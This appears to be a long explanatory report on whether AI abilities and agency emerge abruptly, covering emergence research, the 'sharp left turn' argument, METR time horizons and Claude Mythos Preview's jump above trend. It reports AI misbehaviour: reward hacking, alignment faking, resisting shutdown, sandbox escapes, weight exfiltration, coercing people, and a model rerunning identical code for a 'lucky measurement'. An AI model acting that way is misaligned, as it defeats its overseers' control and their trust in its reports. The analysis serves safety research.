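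The researchers also created jumps on purpose. A family of networks that compressed and rebuilt images improved smoothly with size. When they counted only the images that a network rebuilt to within a strict error limit, a new "ability" seemed to appear suddenly.

The paper explicitly does not rule out real jumps. The largest of the four GPT-3 models had 26 times as many parameters as the next, so a smooth line through the four results can't exclude a sudden change between them. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

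### Fifty steps in a row

The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* raises the question of whether an ability still counts as emergent if it jumps on a pass-or-fail measure but rises smoothly on a finer one. The finer measure is more informative for studying how networks learn, but pass or fail may be what matters to someone deciding whether to leave an agent alone with a job.

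Suppose a job needs 50 correct steps, one mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent. The chance of success is the per-step reliability multiplied by itself 50 times:

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 50 steps | Length of job completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | About 7 steps |
| 99% | 61% | About 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 95% | About 693 steps |

Raising an agent's reliability per step from 90% to 99% looks modest on a chart, but it takes the agent from almost never finishing a multi-step job to usually finishing it. Permission to work unsupervised can then change more abruptly than ability. An owner who requires 80% of jobs to succeed will keep checking an agent that is 99% reliable per step, because it completes only 61% of them. At 99.6%, just over half a percentage point higher, it completes 82%, and the owner may stop checking altogether.

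The scoring objection weakens the claim that something inside the model changed suddenly, but a practical threshold remains. Some dangerous tasks are all-or-nothing. A break-in that fails at the last barrier may do little harm, so a developer who records only completed break-ins could see many scores of zero before the first success. Scoring each step separately would give earlier warning.

The change isn't instantaneous, though. For success on the 50-step job to rise from 10% to 90%, the error rate per step has to fall about 21-fold, from 4.5% to 0.2%. The rise in success takes as long as that fall in errors, whether that is two years or a few days of training.

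Both assumptions behind the table are also doubtful. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that mistakes are not really independent. At one extreme, an agent might do every step correctly on 90% of jobs and every step wrongly on the rest. Its reliability per step is 90%, but it completes 90% of jobs instead of the 0.5% expected if mistakes were independent.

Agents can also repair mistakes, as long as the mistakes are still reversible. If an agent that is 90% reliable on each step notices and fixes nine out of ten mistakes, its effective reliability rises to 99%, and its chance of completing the 50-step job rises from 0.5% to 61%. Learning to check its work could therefore change what an agent can do alone more quickly than gradual improvement on each step would.

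### Jumps that survive finer scoring

If the scoring objection is right, jumps should vanish under a continuous measure, but some have not. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, using the same data and basic design. They tested the models on 12 sets of questions in English and Chinese. For three models, they also tested snapshots taken about every 43 billion tokens to track performance during training.

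On eight sets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, harder exams and mathematical word problems, models of every size performed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2. Du and colleagues then checked the two exams with continuous measures, and the probability that models assigned to the right option also began to rise only near that threshold.

This is good evidence that the pattern isn't purely an artifact of how abilities are scored. But Du and colleagues found that scores climbed gradually after the threshold rather than jumping. The result would also help developers, because loss is easy to track during training. Once they know the loss at which one model gains an ability, other models trained on the same data should gain it at about the same loss. Developers can't use this method to anticipate abilities whose thresholds nobody has found yet.

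*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) offers a different counterexample: an information-retrieval problem that a network needs a minimum number of layers to solve at a given difficulty, whatever marking scheme is used. Developers fix the number of layers before training begins, so this explains why a larger model might do something a smaller one can't, but not why a model might change partway through a run.

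Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, criticised both sides of the dispute. Researchers usually train one model of each size because training is expensive. Zhao and colleagues trained small models from hundreds of random seeds, which set a network's starting parameters and the order of its data. In one task, models practised adding numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that had learned to add longer numbers and one that had not. The groups remained distinct under a continuous measure of error.

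The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models grew. But the most common result switched from failure to success at a particular size, where successes began to outnumber failures. Anyone who trained a single model of each size would probably have seen a jump at about that size.

They found a similar split in a real language model, Qwen2.5, after resetting its last layer with 80 different seeds and training it further on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, the half-billion-parameter version nearly always scored close to zero. At 10%, some runs stayed near zero and others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, every run scored around 25% or higher. Much of the difference was whether a run had learned to answer in multiple-choice format, a simpler skill than knowing the answers.

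For a developer, this means that a single training run is one sample from a range of possible outcomes. A small trial model that didn't learn a dangerous ability might have learned it with a different random seed, and the same is true of a large model near the threshold. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, cites a finding that changing a single starting parameter by one part in ten billion can affect a network as much as replacing all its starting values with new random ones. Havlík, a philosopher, argues that abilities are emergent because they arise from the cooperation of many simple parts, and that the dispute over scoring misses this. That may be right, but abilities that arise this way can appear gradually or suddenly.

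### Abrupt changes within one run

The clearest case of an abrupt change during training involves a simple way of learning from context. If a story mentions "Ottoline Marsh" and a page later says "Ottoline" again, a model can guess "Marsh" by finding the earlier "Ottoline" and copying what came next. The parts of the network that do this are called induction heads. They depend on previous-token heads, which track which token came before each token.

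Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models in 2022. According to *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025), every model with more than one layer changed abruptly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, just as its induction heads formed. The benefit from context rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 on the logarithmic scale of the loss, which means context went from raising the typical probability of the right token by at most 16% to raising it by about half. A change that took 2.5 billion tokens would occupy one four-thousandth of a ten-trillion-token run.

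*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports a similar change in Pythia, a set of models whose developers published snapshots from throughout training. At about 1.07 billion tokens, the models were hardly any better at predicting a random sequence when it appeared a second time. By the next snapshot they were copying it very well, and their induction score had risen from 0.019 to 0.93. But the previous-token heads had already reached about ten times their starting level in the earlier snapshot, so someone who knew to measure them would have had a warning. The smallest model later lost much of its induction ability, so an abrupt gain isn't always permanent.

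Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause of such jumps. They studied five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. The tasks included continuing a repeated sequence and working out which person in a sentence received something. On individual questions, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between consecutive snapshots, which were 1,000 steps apart for most of the 143,000-step run. The timing of the jump varied between seeds. Larger models jumped earlier on average, and some of the smaller models never did.

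Baherwani and colleagues then took the snapshot from just before a jump in performance and gave 16 of its attention heads the patterns they would have just after it. Attention heads are the parts of a network that select which earlier tokens to use. This change alone recovered most of the missing performance, so the earlier snapshot already had nearly everything it needed for the task except attention to the right tokens.

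This helps explain how the loss can fall smoothly while abilities jump. An ability that depends on several parts appears when the model learns the last one. If thousands of narrow abilities appear at different times, average performance across them rises smoothly. A broad skill that draws on many of them would then probably improve gradually, unless they were all missing the same part.

Another abrupt change is called grokking, or delayed generalisation. It first appeared in small networks learning arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. Power and colleagues found that these networks first memorised their practice problems and did no better than chance on new ones. After much more training on the same problems, they suddenly solved the new ones perfectly (recounted in Hong and Hong, 2025, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*).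 Du and colleagues point out that, unlike these small networks, a large language model usually hasn't fitted its data closely during pretraining, though it may have done so for particular patterns such as addition.

In their own experiment, from November 2025, Hong and Hong trained a network with 3.6 million parameters to write like Shakespeare one character at a time. They repeated the training with five random seeds and sampled the network's writing as it learned. The loss fell smoothly, but around step 250 of 600 the variety of non-words in the writing peaked and then collapsed, and the average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 letters. Statistical measures of how regularly words occurred also changed sharply around then.

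Hong and Hong present these as continuous measures that avoid the scoring objection, but that is only partly true, because they counted a word as correct only if every letter was right. A network that gradually gets better at letters will start producing long words later than short ones, for the same reason that an agent completes 50-step jobs later than five-step ones. The experiment shows that behaviour can change visibly while the loss changes smoothly. It is weaker evidence of a sudden reorganisation inside the network than the work on induction heads, where researchers identified the parts that changed.

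*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a model's internals and its behaviour may not change at the same time or equally abruptly. It concludes that if a little extra training can add an ability, testing how earlier snapshots behave gives only limited assurance about the final model.

### From ability to agency

None of these abrupt changes turned a tool into an agent, since a tool can copy a name from earlier in a text, add long numbers and answer in multiple-choice format. Nearly all the evidence also comes from models learning to predict text or solve fixed problems. These studies don't cover reinforcement learning, which is more likely to produce a tendency to pursue an outcome.

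A jump in ability could still make a system seem to have suddenly become an agent. For example, a coding model might always try another repair when the first one fails. While its repairs rarely work, it gives up or runs out of time after a few attempts, and its owner sees an unreliable tool. If its repairs then become good enough, the same persistence lets it work for hours. The model was already persistent before its repairs improved, and a developer could have discovered this by looking at what it did after failing instead of how often it succeeded.

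Conversely, a little more training could remove a model's habit of stopping to ask for instructions without adding any skill. The model would then do much more on its own, but ability tests would show nothing unusual. So evidence that abilities improve smoothly can't rule out an abrupt change in agency.

### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares made the best-known argument that a leap in ability would also make an AI system uncontrollable. In 2022, Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, called this leap the "sharp left turn". His argument has roughly four premises:

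1. At some point a developer will train a system that works well far outside the situations it trained in. It will master subjects such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less alone.
2. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so different systems are drawn towards the same general competence.
3. No comparable force draws a system towards the goals its developer wants. A highly competent system could pursue almost any goal.
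4. Competence works against trained restraints. A system that can reason well about its goal will see that being shut down would usually prevent it from achieving that goal.

**Conclusion:** when ability leaps, good behaviour will not carry over to the new situations, and restraints that worked before will fail.

Soares imagines a company that trains AI systems in video games. The systems follow instructions in English, let certain characters remove them from a game, refrain from strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft and answer moral questions well. The company decides that alignment was easy. Then one system takes what Soares calls the "sharp left turn", when its abilities begin to generalize far beyond its training. It still judges evidence well but is no longer willing to be switched off.

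His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that led to more surviving offspring, including hunger and sexual desire. Once people could reason about reproduction, they didn't adopt it as their overriding goal, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without conceiving.

The systems in Soares's example pursue objectives from the start, so he isn't describing a tool that becomes an agent. He claims that people could lose control of an agent at the moment it becomes much more capable. By the turn, he means a gain in general intelligence something like the difference between chimpanzees and humans, which doesn't require an AI to rewrite itself.

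The first premise includes the claim of suddenness, and Soares offers little direct support for it. He observes that humans with machines can fly far faster and higher than other animals and carry far more weight. But people existed for hundreds of thousands of years before they built aircraft, and they learned how by accumulating knowledge over many generations. The example suggests that general intelligence eventually changes what a species can do, but it is much weaker evidence for a change within one training run. Soares mentions the reply that culture made the difference, rather than a leap in individual ability, but chooses not to argue the point further.

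One commenter on the post asked why a system should become good at pursuing goals at about the same time as it becomes good at science. Even if both skills have the same underlying logic, one might come much earlier. The commenter compared the expectation that they arrive together to that of someone before the industrial revolution who knew that matter and energy are equivalent and inferred that people with abundant energy would soon create matter in bulk. That person would have been wrong, because making even a small amount of matter takes an enormous amount of energy. If scientific ability came first, people might have a very capable tool for some time before they had a dangerous agent.

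Another weakness of the evolutionary analogy is that developers can inspect a model, test it and change its training, whereas natural selection had no foresight and couldn't correct humans along the way. Soares accepts that this gives people a better chance than natural selection had, but he doesn't think current research uses that advantage well.

Others argue, against his central claim, that alignment generalises farther than ability. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the debate, sets out both cases and traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how autonomous or supervised the AI would be. This seems right. If people check a system's work at every stage, they can correct its behaviour as its abilities grow. If it learns for long periods by trial and error without anyone following what it does, its abilities could grow faster than people correct its behaviour.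 The review reaches a mostly pessimistic conclusion.

Evidence can't easily settle the matter, because Soares expects a system to behave well before the turn. He admits it's inconvenient that sceptics may stay sceptical until it's too late. He says he might change his mind if systems passed important thresholds of ability without a turn. Agents have since solved major open problems in mathematics, and developers can still retrain them when they misbehave, which counts somewhat against his view. But his argument is about systems that could overpower everyone else, which current models can't do.

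### How misbehaviour develops in training

A more direct approach is to watch undesirable behaviour develop. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how a model may start by exploiting a weak test on one task, then learn a general way of finding what the marking system rewards and apply it to new tasks. In some cases the model also adapts its behaviour to its evaluator, for example by appearing to accept its developer's aims during training while keeping other ones. The developer's improvements to the evaluation can correct the behaviour or teach the model to hide it.

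This is a plausible route from a narrow trick to something resembling strategy, and it suggests that a developer might see early stages before late ones. But the order doesn't establish how quickly the stages would arrive. Each could take weeks or appear between two snapshots.

In a related case called emergent misalignment, extra training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. Turner and colleagues reported an abrupt internal change in such models in 2025. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes an attempt to replicate that finding. The researchers made models misbehave but found no internal transition that reliably predicted when the misbehaviour would begin. They saw occasional changes in the parameters, but these were inconsistent and often didn't coincide with changes in behaviour.

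At first, a small number of good examples seemed to correct a model's misbehaviour almost immediately. But when the researchers adjusted the training data without altering its meaning, models again went through repeated cycles of misbehaving and recovering. The researchers suspect that superficial features of the data and the choice of tests partly explain the effect. A developer who saw a model's conduct change suddenly would therefore have to check whether its aims had changed or only its response to a certain style of text.

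To find out whether agency itself can appear suddenly, researchers would need to save snapshots of a model throughout reinforcement learning and give each one the same jobs in the same scaffold. They could add obstacles and record whether the model stopped, asked for help or looked for a workaround, scoring each choice separately from success on the whole job. They would also need several training runs with different random seeds, since Zhao and colleagues showed how much runs can differ. Outsiders can do this with small public models like Pythia, but only the developers have snapshots of the most capable systems.

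## Have individual models jumped ahead of the trend?

Only a developer can compare snapshots of its most capable systems, but outsiders can compare the models it publishes. If abilities sometimes jump, a new model should occasionally score far above the trend set by earlier models. Such a jump between models would be weaker evidence than one within a single training run.

### How to measure a jump

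A discontinuity is an advance well ahead of the previous trend, and its size is the number of years by which it is ahead. Suppose a record usually rises by 2 points a year, and a new machine beats a year-old record by 20 points. Ordinary progress accounts for 2 of those points. The other 18 would normally have taken nine more years, so the machine is nine years ahead of the trend.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, applied this measure to nearly 40 technological trends in a 2020 historical study. It found ten events that clearly jumped more than a century ahead of a trend, and dozens of smaller or less certain jumps. The first nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per kilogram of explosive. Other cases included the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic and the George Washington Bridge. The researchers looked for trends where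 someone already suspected a jump, so their count doesn't show how often jumps occur in ordinary trends.

A jump on one measure may also matter little in practice. The steamship Great Eastern, launched in 1858, was several times larger than any earlier ship but lost its owners a lot of money.

### What Christiano and Yudkowsky expect

Paul Christiano, who led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, expects AI progress to be very fast but continuous. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he proposed a test based on how quickly the world economy doubles. Doubling now takes more than 20 years, and AI might one day reduce that to one. Christiano expects the economy to complete a four-year doubling before it begins a one-year doubling. He argues that when many well-funded groups are competing, someone will probably build a slightly worse version of an extraordinary system before anyone builds the system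 itself, and that the worse version will already be valuable.

Yudkowsky expects the changes that matter to be abrupt, even if some measurements rise smoothly. One of his examples is the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. As physicists added layers of uranium and graphite, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced rose gradually. Any reaction died out while that number was below 1, but at 1.0006 the reaction doubled about every two minutes. He thinks an AI's general ability could pass a similar point, after which it sustains its own growth.

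If Christiano is right, each model should beat the last by roughly what the recent trend and any extra spending would suggest, rivals should be only months behind, and weaker versions of a dangerous ability should turn up in earlier models. If Yudkowsky is right, scores may follow a smooth line for years, but no one will be able to tell from that line when a model will gain the ability that changes everything, and the leader may be far ahead when that happens.

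In a long exchange in 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a bet because they expected similar things in the near term. They did disagree about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Christiano gave an AI an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Yudkowsky had thought this at least twice as likely as Christiano had, so the result is modest evidence in favour of his forecast. It concerns how fast AI improved more than whether it improved in jumps.

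### METR's time horizon

To say that a model is ahead of a trend, someone first needs a measure that works for both weak and strong models. METR's time horizon uses the length of tasks, in human working time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the method:

1. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software and research, and METR records how long they take.
2. METR runs each model about eight times on every task, usually in the same scaffold, and records how often it succeeds.
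3. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. It finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has this form, where *t* is the human time, *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

If a model has a horizon of two hours and *b* is 1, it should succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The hours measure how long the work takes a person, so the model might finish in ten minutes. METR chooses tasks that it can state clearly and score, so a model with a two-hour horizon may not be able to do half of all two-hour jobs.

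METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, estimates that the horizon of the best models doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, which METR rounds to seven months. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days for models released since 2024. At these rates, the horizon grows by a factor of about 4, 7 and 17 a year, respectively. Growth that was already exponential has accelerated, but this is consistent with Christiano's view because the gains are spread over many models.

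The individual estimates are rough. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 170 to 729. When METR expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks and moved to new testing software, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although most of the models were the same.

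The main shortage is of long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just 5 of those and estimated the rest. The method also works only if models fail some tasks. If a model completes nearly all of them, the 50% point lies beyond the longest tasks, where the curve is mostly guesswork. By November 2026, METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was reporting that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

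### Claude Mythos Preview

The best candidate for a jump is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Commenters immediately argued about it in a forum thread, *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*. One converted the model's score on a programming test into a time horizon 5.7 times that of Opus 4.6, which came out 61 days earlier. This implied that time horizons were doubling every 24 days. The commenter called it a "huge discontinuous jump", but admitted that the test has an unknown ceiling below 100%, which makes converting scores near the top unreliable.

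METR's own measurement suggested a much smaller jump. It tested an early version of Claude Mythos in March and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR had estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, so a 5.7-fold jump would have meant 68 hours, which is above the top of that interval.

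Mythos Preview's estimated time horizon of 16 hours is close to what the trend predicted. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025, a doubling every 89 days gives about 15 hours by the day of the announcement. A doubling every 131 days gives about 11 hours, which would put Mythos Preview some two and a half months ahead. But the estimate's interval runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. On the faster trend, the low end would put the model more than two months behind and the high end more than five months ahead, so the time horizon is too uncertain to show whether the model jumped ahead.

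#### The capabilities index

Anthropic found a clearer departure with an index that combines many tests. It adapted the index from one by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The method comes from exam design and estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every test together:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Models given different tests can share one scale if enough tests overlap. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, mostly its own, and fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points.

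Anthropic split the trend at an earlier model and divided the rate of improvement after the split by the rate before it. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three models it used for the split. The rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the split at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the split at Opus 4.6.

The larger ratio looks alarming mainly because it covers such a short time. Suppose a model is 6 points above a trend that rises by 14 points a year. If the later period lasts a year, the trend adds 14 points and the jump adds 6, so growth is 1.4 times the old rate. If the later period lasts two months, the trend adds only 2.3 points, and the same jump makes growth appear to be 3.6 times the old rate.

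A model's distance above the line through earlier models is therefore a better guide. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7, which followed nine days after Mythos Preview, put Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above that line and Opus 4.7 about 1.0 point above it. The line rose by 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the trend and Opus 4.7 was less than one month ahead.

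#### Cybersecurity

Epoch AI built a separate cybersecurity index from about fifteen tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval of 3 to 13 months) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (interval of 1 to 5 months).

Most of these tests measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw in a program. Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in computing credits to the search. Spending more on a search with an older model would also have turned up more flaws. In curl, a heavily inspected program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

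Epoch AI also compared two versions of Mythos Preview. The early version, an internal snapshot, was about as good as GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks. The April version, which partners received, was much stronger. It completed a simulated attack called Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten.

Of the evidence on Mythos Preview, this comparison bears most directly on the fear that a model could cross the threshold while still inside the developer, because it follows one model during its development. Anthropic's staff got the first usable version on 24 February, so the two snapshots were probably no more than about six weeks apart. If the early version was roughly three months ahead of the trend and the later one seven, the model gained about four months of ordinary progress in those weeks. The intervals for the two estimates overlap, so the true gain could be much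 smaller or larger. Even so, a test of the early snapshot would have been a poor guide to what partners received.

### Was it a bigger model, faster progress or the tests?

The tests could have exaggerated the jump. Anthropic reports that most of the benchmarks in its index were too easy for Mythos Preview, which left few that could measure its ability precisely. It also warns that another reasonable choice of benchmarks could make the model look more or less impressive. In one Firefox security test, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so very reliably. But nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes used the same two flaws, so a modest gain in skill might explain much of the difference.

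Another test shows hardly any jump. Models try to speed up the training of a small language model, and Anthropic re-ran the test in June 2026 after discovering that differences between processors had distorted earlier scores, in one case by 59%:

| Model, in order of release | Average speed-up | Compared with the best earlier model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.0× | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.3× | 0.8 |
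| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.6× | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5× | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.8× | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.5× | 1.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 60.8× | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.7× | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.6× | 0.5 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 69.6× | 1.1 |

Mythos Preview set a record here, but Opus 4.5 had improved on its predecessors by a larger factor, so April 2026 doesn't stand out in this table.

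Still, the tests probably don't explain the whole jump. Epoch AI's cyber index and Anthropic's general index use largely different tests, and both put Mythos Preview months ahead of the trend. The change in slope also stayed fairly stable when Anthropic removed groups of tests and models.

The simplest explanation is a larger training run. In the forum thread, another commenter replied that a sudden increase in model size and pretraining compute should produce a result above the trend. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes Opus 4.7's return to the earlier trend as confirmation that Mythos Preview was ahead because it was larger. He adds that Anthropic probably waited longer before evaluating Mythos Preview than it had with other models.

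Anthropic interviewed the people responsible and instead attributes the gains it could identify to specific advances that human researchers made with little help from the AI models then available. It has kept the details secret, so outsiders can't judge how much came from research and how much from size. The two could easily be connected, for example if the research made a larger training run worthwhile. Neither explanation requires AI to have sped up its own development.

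The jump would be more worrying if it started a lasting acceleration, in which each model helps to build the next one faster. Anthropic argued in April that this had not yet happened. Its technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power for experiments. Anthropic calculated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large, or about fortyfold. If progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, a fourfold gain would make it about 1.3 times as fast as normal.

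### What later models show

If the trend jumped only once, later models should stay about the same distance above the old line, but if it has lastingly accelerated, that distance should keep growing.

In June, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 were on the old trend line, while Mythos 5 was above it by about as much as Mythos Preview. In September it reported that Mythos 5.1 was also above the line by about that much, and concluded that Mythos Preview's jump was "a one-time event". In its September calculation, Mythos 5 scored 159.5 and Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0. That gain of 2.5 points in twelve weeks is equivalent to about 11 points a year, slightly slower than the old trend.

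The test was weak, however, because the scores are so uncertain. If Anthropic's rate of progress had doubled in April, Mythos 5 would have scored only about 2.4 points higher in June, when its 95% confidence interval was 8 points wide. By September the difference would have been about 5.5 points, but Mythos 5.1's interval was nearly 11 points wide. Adding new benchmarks had also lowered Mythos 5's score by 1.8 points since June. These results fit a single jump best, but they don't rule out a doubling.

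Size alone also explains the later models less well. Opus 4.8 was still on the old trend line in May, but by September Opus 5 scored 160.7, level with the Mythos models. Either Opus 5 was a larger model too, or the improvements behind Mythos Preview had reached Anthropic's other models.

The most thorough outside study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), supports an acceleration. It drew on eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's data and staff. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the reason. It tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other causes had mattered more in late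 2025.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. The faster period therefore includes Mythos Preview, and a single jump would raise its average. An extra 5.8 points in a year that would normally gain 13.6 makes that year's progress a little over 40% faster. On these figures, the April jump could account for nearly half of a doubling in the rate of progress, and METR's other explanations would have to account for the rest.

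The estimate also depends on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on the capabilities index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (METR's 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable methods gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or that other developers tune their models more closely to the tests. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't check which explanation is more likely.

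The two newest families of models don't settle the question. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Anthropic's November model as moderately more capable than its predecessor, which is what either account would predict over two months. In one biology exercise, graders estimated that participants using Mythos 5.2 would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their results without it, compared with 8.4 days for those using Opus 5.5. That's a large gain, but one exercise can't establish a trend. OpenAI's GPT-6 models are hard to place on Anthropic's index because it relies mostly on internal tests and shares few results with other developers.

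Most likely, Mythos Preview was a single jump several months ahead of the trend, and Anthropic's progress also sped up over the following half-year, with AI increasingly among the reasons. Mowshowitz goes further, writing that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration, but it measured clearly specified tasks, and much of research is harder to specify.

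So far, the record looks more like Christiano's picture than Yudkowsky's. Mythos Preview was months ahead of the trend, but a competitor had a model three months ahead in cyber tasks at about the same time, and earlier models already had weaker versions of the same abilities. However, Yudkowsky never claimed that every model would break the trend. He could say that the important threshold lies higher, and one model's lead of a few months isn't enough to locate it.

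### Why a higher score is not a change of kind

Even a confirmed jump in Anthropic's index would show that a model had become more capable, not necessarily more autonomous. The index combines hundreds of results into one number, and a model could raise it by answering hard questions better, which a tool can do.

METR gives the models a scaffold and a goal from the beginning when it measures their time horizons. GPT-4, with a horizon of about four minutes, was already choosing actions and reading the results, as Opus 4.5 did with a horizon of over five hours. A longer horizon means people can leave a model alone with more work. Although these long tasks make the time horizon seem closer to agency, the increase doesn't show that models started pursuing outcomes at some point between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5.

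How long a model keeps working can also change its score without any change in skill. Opus 4.8 scored more than a third lower than Opus 4.7 at speeding up training because it stopped sooner. Anthropic found that it typically made one further round of improvements and judged the result good enough. Its best attempts were nearly as good as Opus 4.7's. A future model that keeps working longer could show an equally large rise.

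In records of its work, Mythos Preview was persistent but lacked good judgement. After optimising some code, it ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating identical code in the hope of a lucky measurement. In its notes, it described one as "same code, lucky measurement". No capability index would have revealed this behaviour, which looks like the pursuit of an outcome because the model kept trying to improve a number after it had stopped measuring real improvement.

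Anthropic's staff didn't think the higher scores had made the model independent either. When Anthropic surveyed 18 of them, only one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. They listed managing an ambiguous task for a week without supervision among its main weaknesses.

METR's estimate of at least 16 hours came from an early version of Mythos Preview, so the model could already do long tasks in a scaffold before Anthropic finished the April version from the same training run. If its hacking skill then jumped within a few weeks, the jump made an existing agent more dangerous rather than turning a tool into an agent.

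## Why the change could happen inside a developer before release

METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, weeks before Anthropic announced the model. Anthropic's staff had been using it since February. People who expect a loss of control to begin inside a company have periods like this in mind.

Some researchers argue that models already take actions while a developer trains and tests them. Staff then use the strongest models for weeks or months before customers can, possibly with weaker safeguards. If those models do AI research, the developer's private systems may pull further ahead of its public ones. Outsiders can't see any of this, so they can't step in.

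### Acting before training ends

In reinforcement learning, a model runs code and operates programs long before its training ends. In its January 2025 statement, METR said that during internal use, or even during training, an agent with unintended goals might try to sabotage further AI research, copy its parameters off the company's hardware, or persuade or coerce people into helping it.

METR also pointed out that training is harder to reverse than release. A company can end the risk from customers' use by withdrawing the product, and the risk from internal use by telling its staff to stop. But as long as the parameters exist, someone could steal them, even if nobody is running the model. METR compared this with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where strict security rules apply long before deployment.

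A snapshot from the last days of a training run is probably almost as capable as the finished model, though an early one may not be capable enough to do much harm. Sandboxes limit what a model in training can reach, but agents have escaped them. Moody (2026), writing in Techdirt in September, counted three major incidents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists automatic monitoring of training and evaluations as well as sandboxing, so the company doesn't rely on sandboxes alone.

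### How long staff have a model to themselves

Mythos Preview is the best-documented case:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since internal use began |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff got the first usable version | 0 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announced the model and limited access for partners | 42 |
| 9 June | The public got Claude Fable 5, a successor with extra safeguards | 105 |

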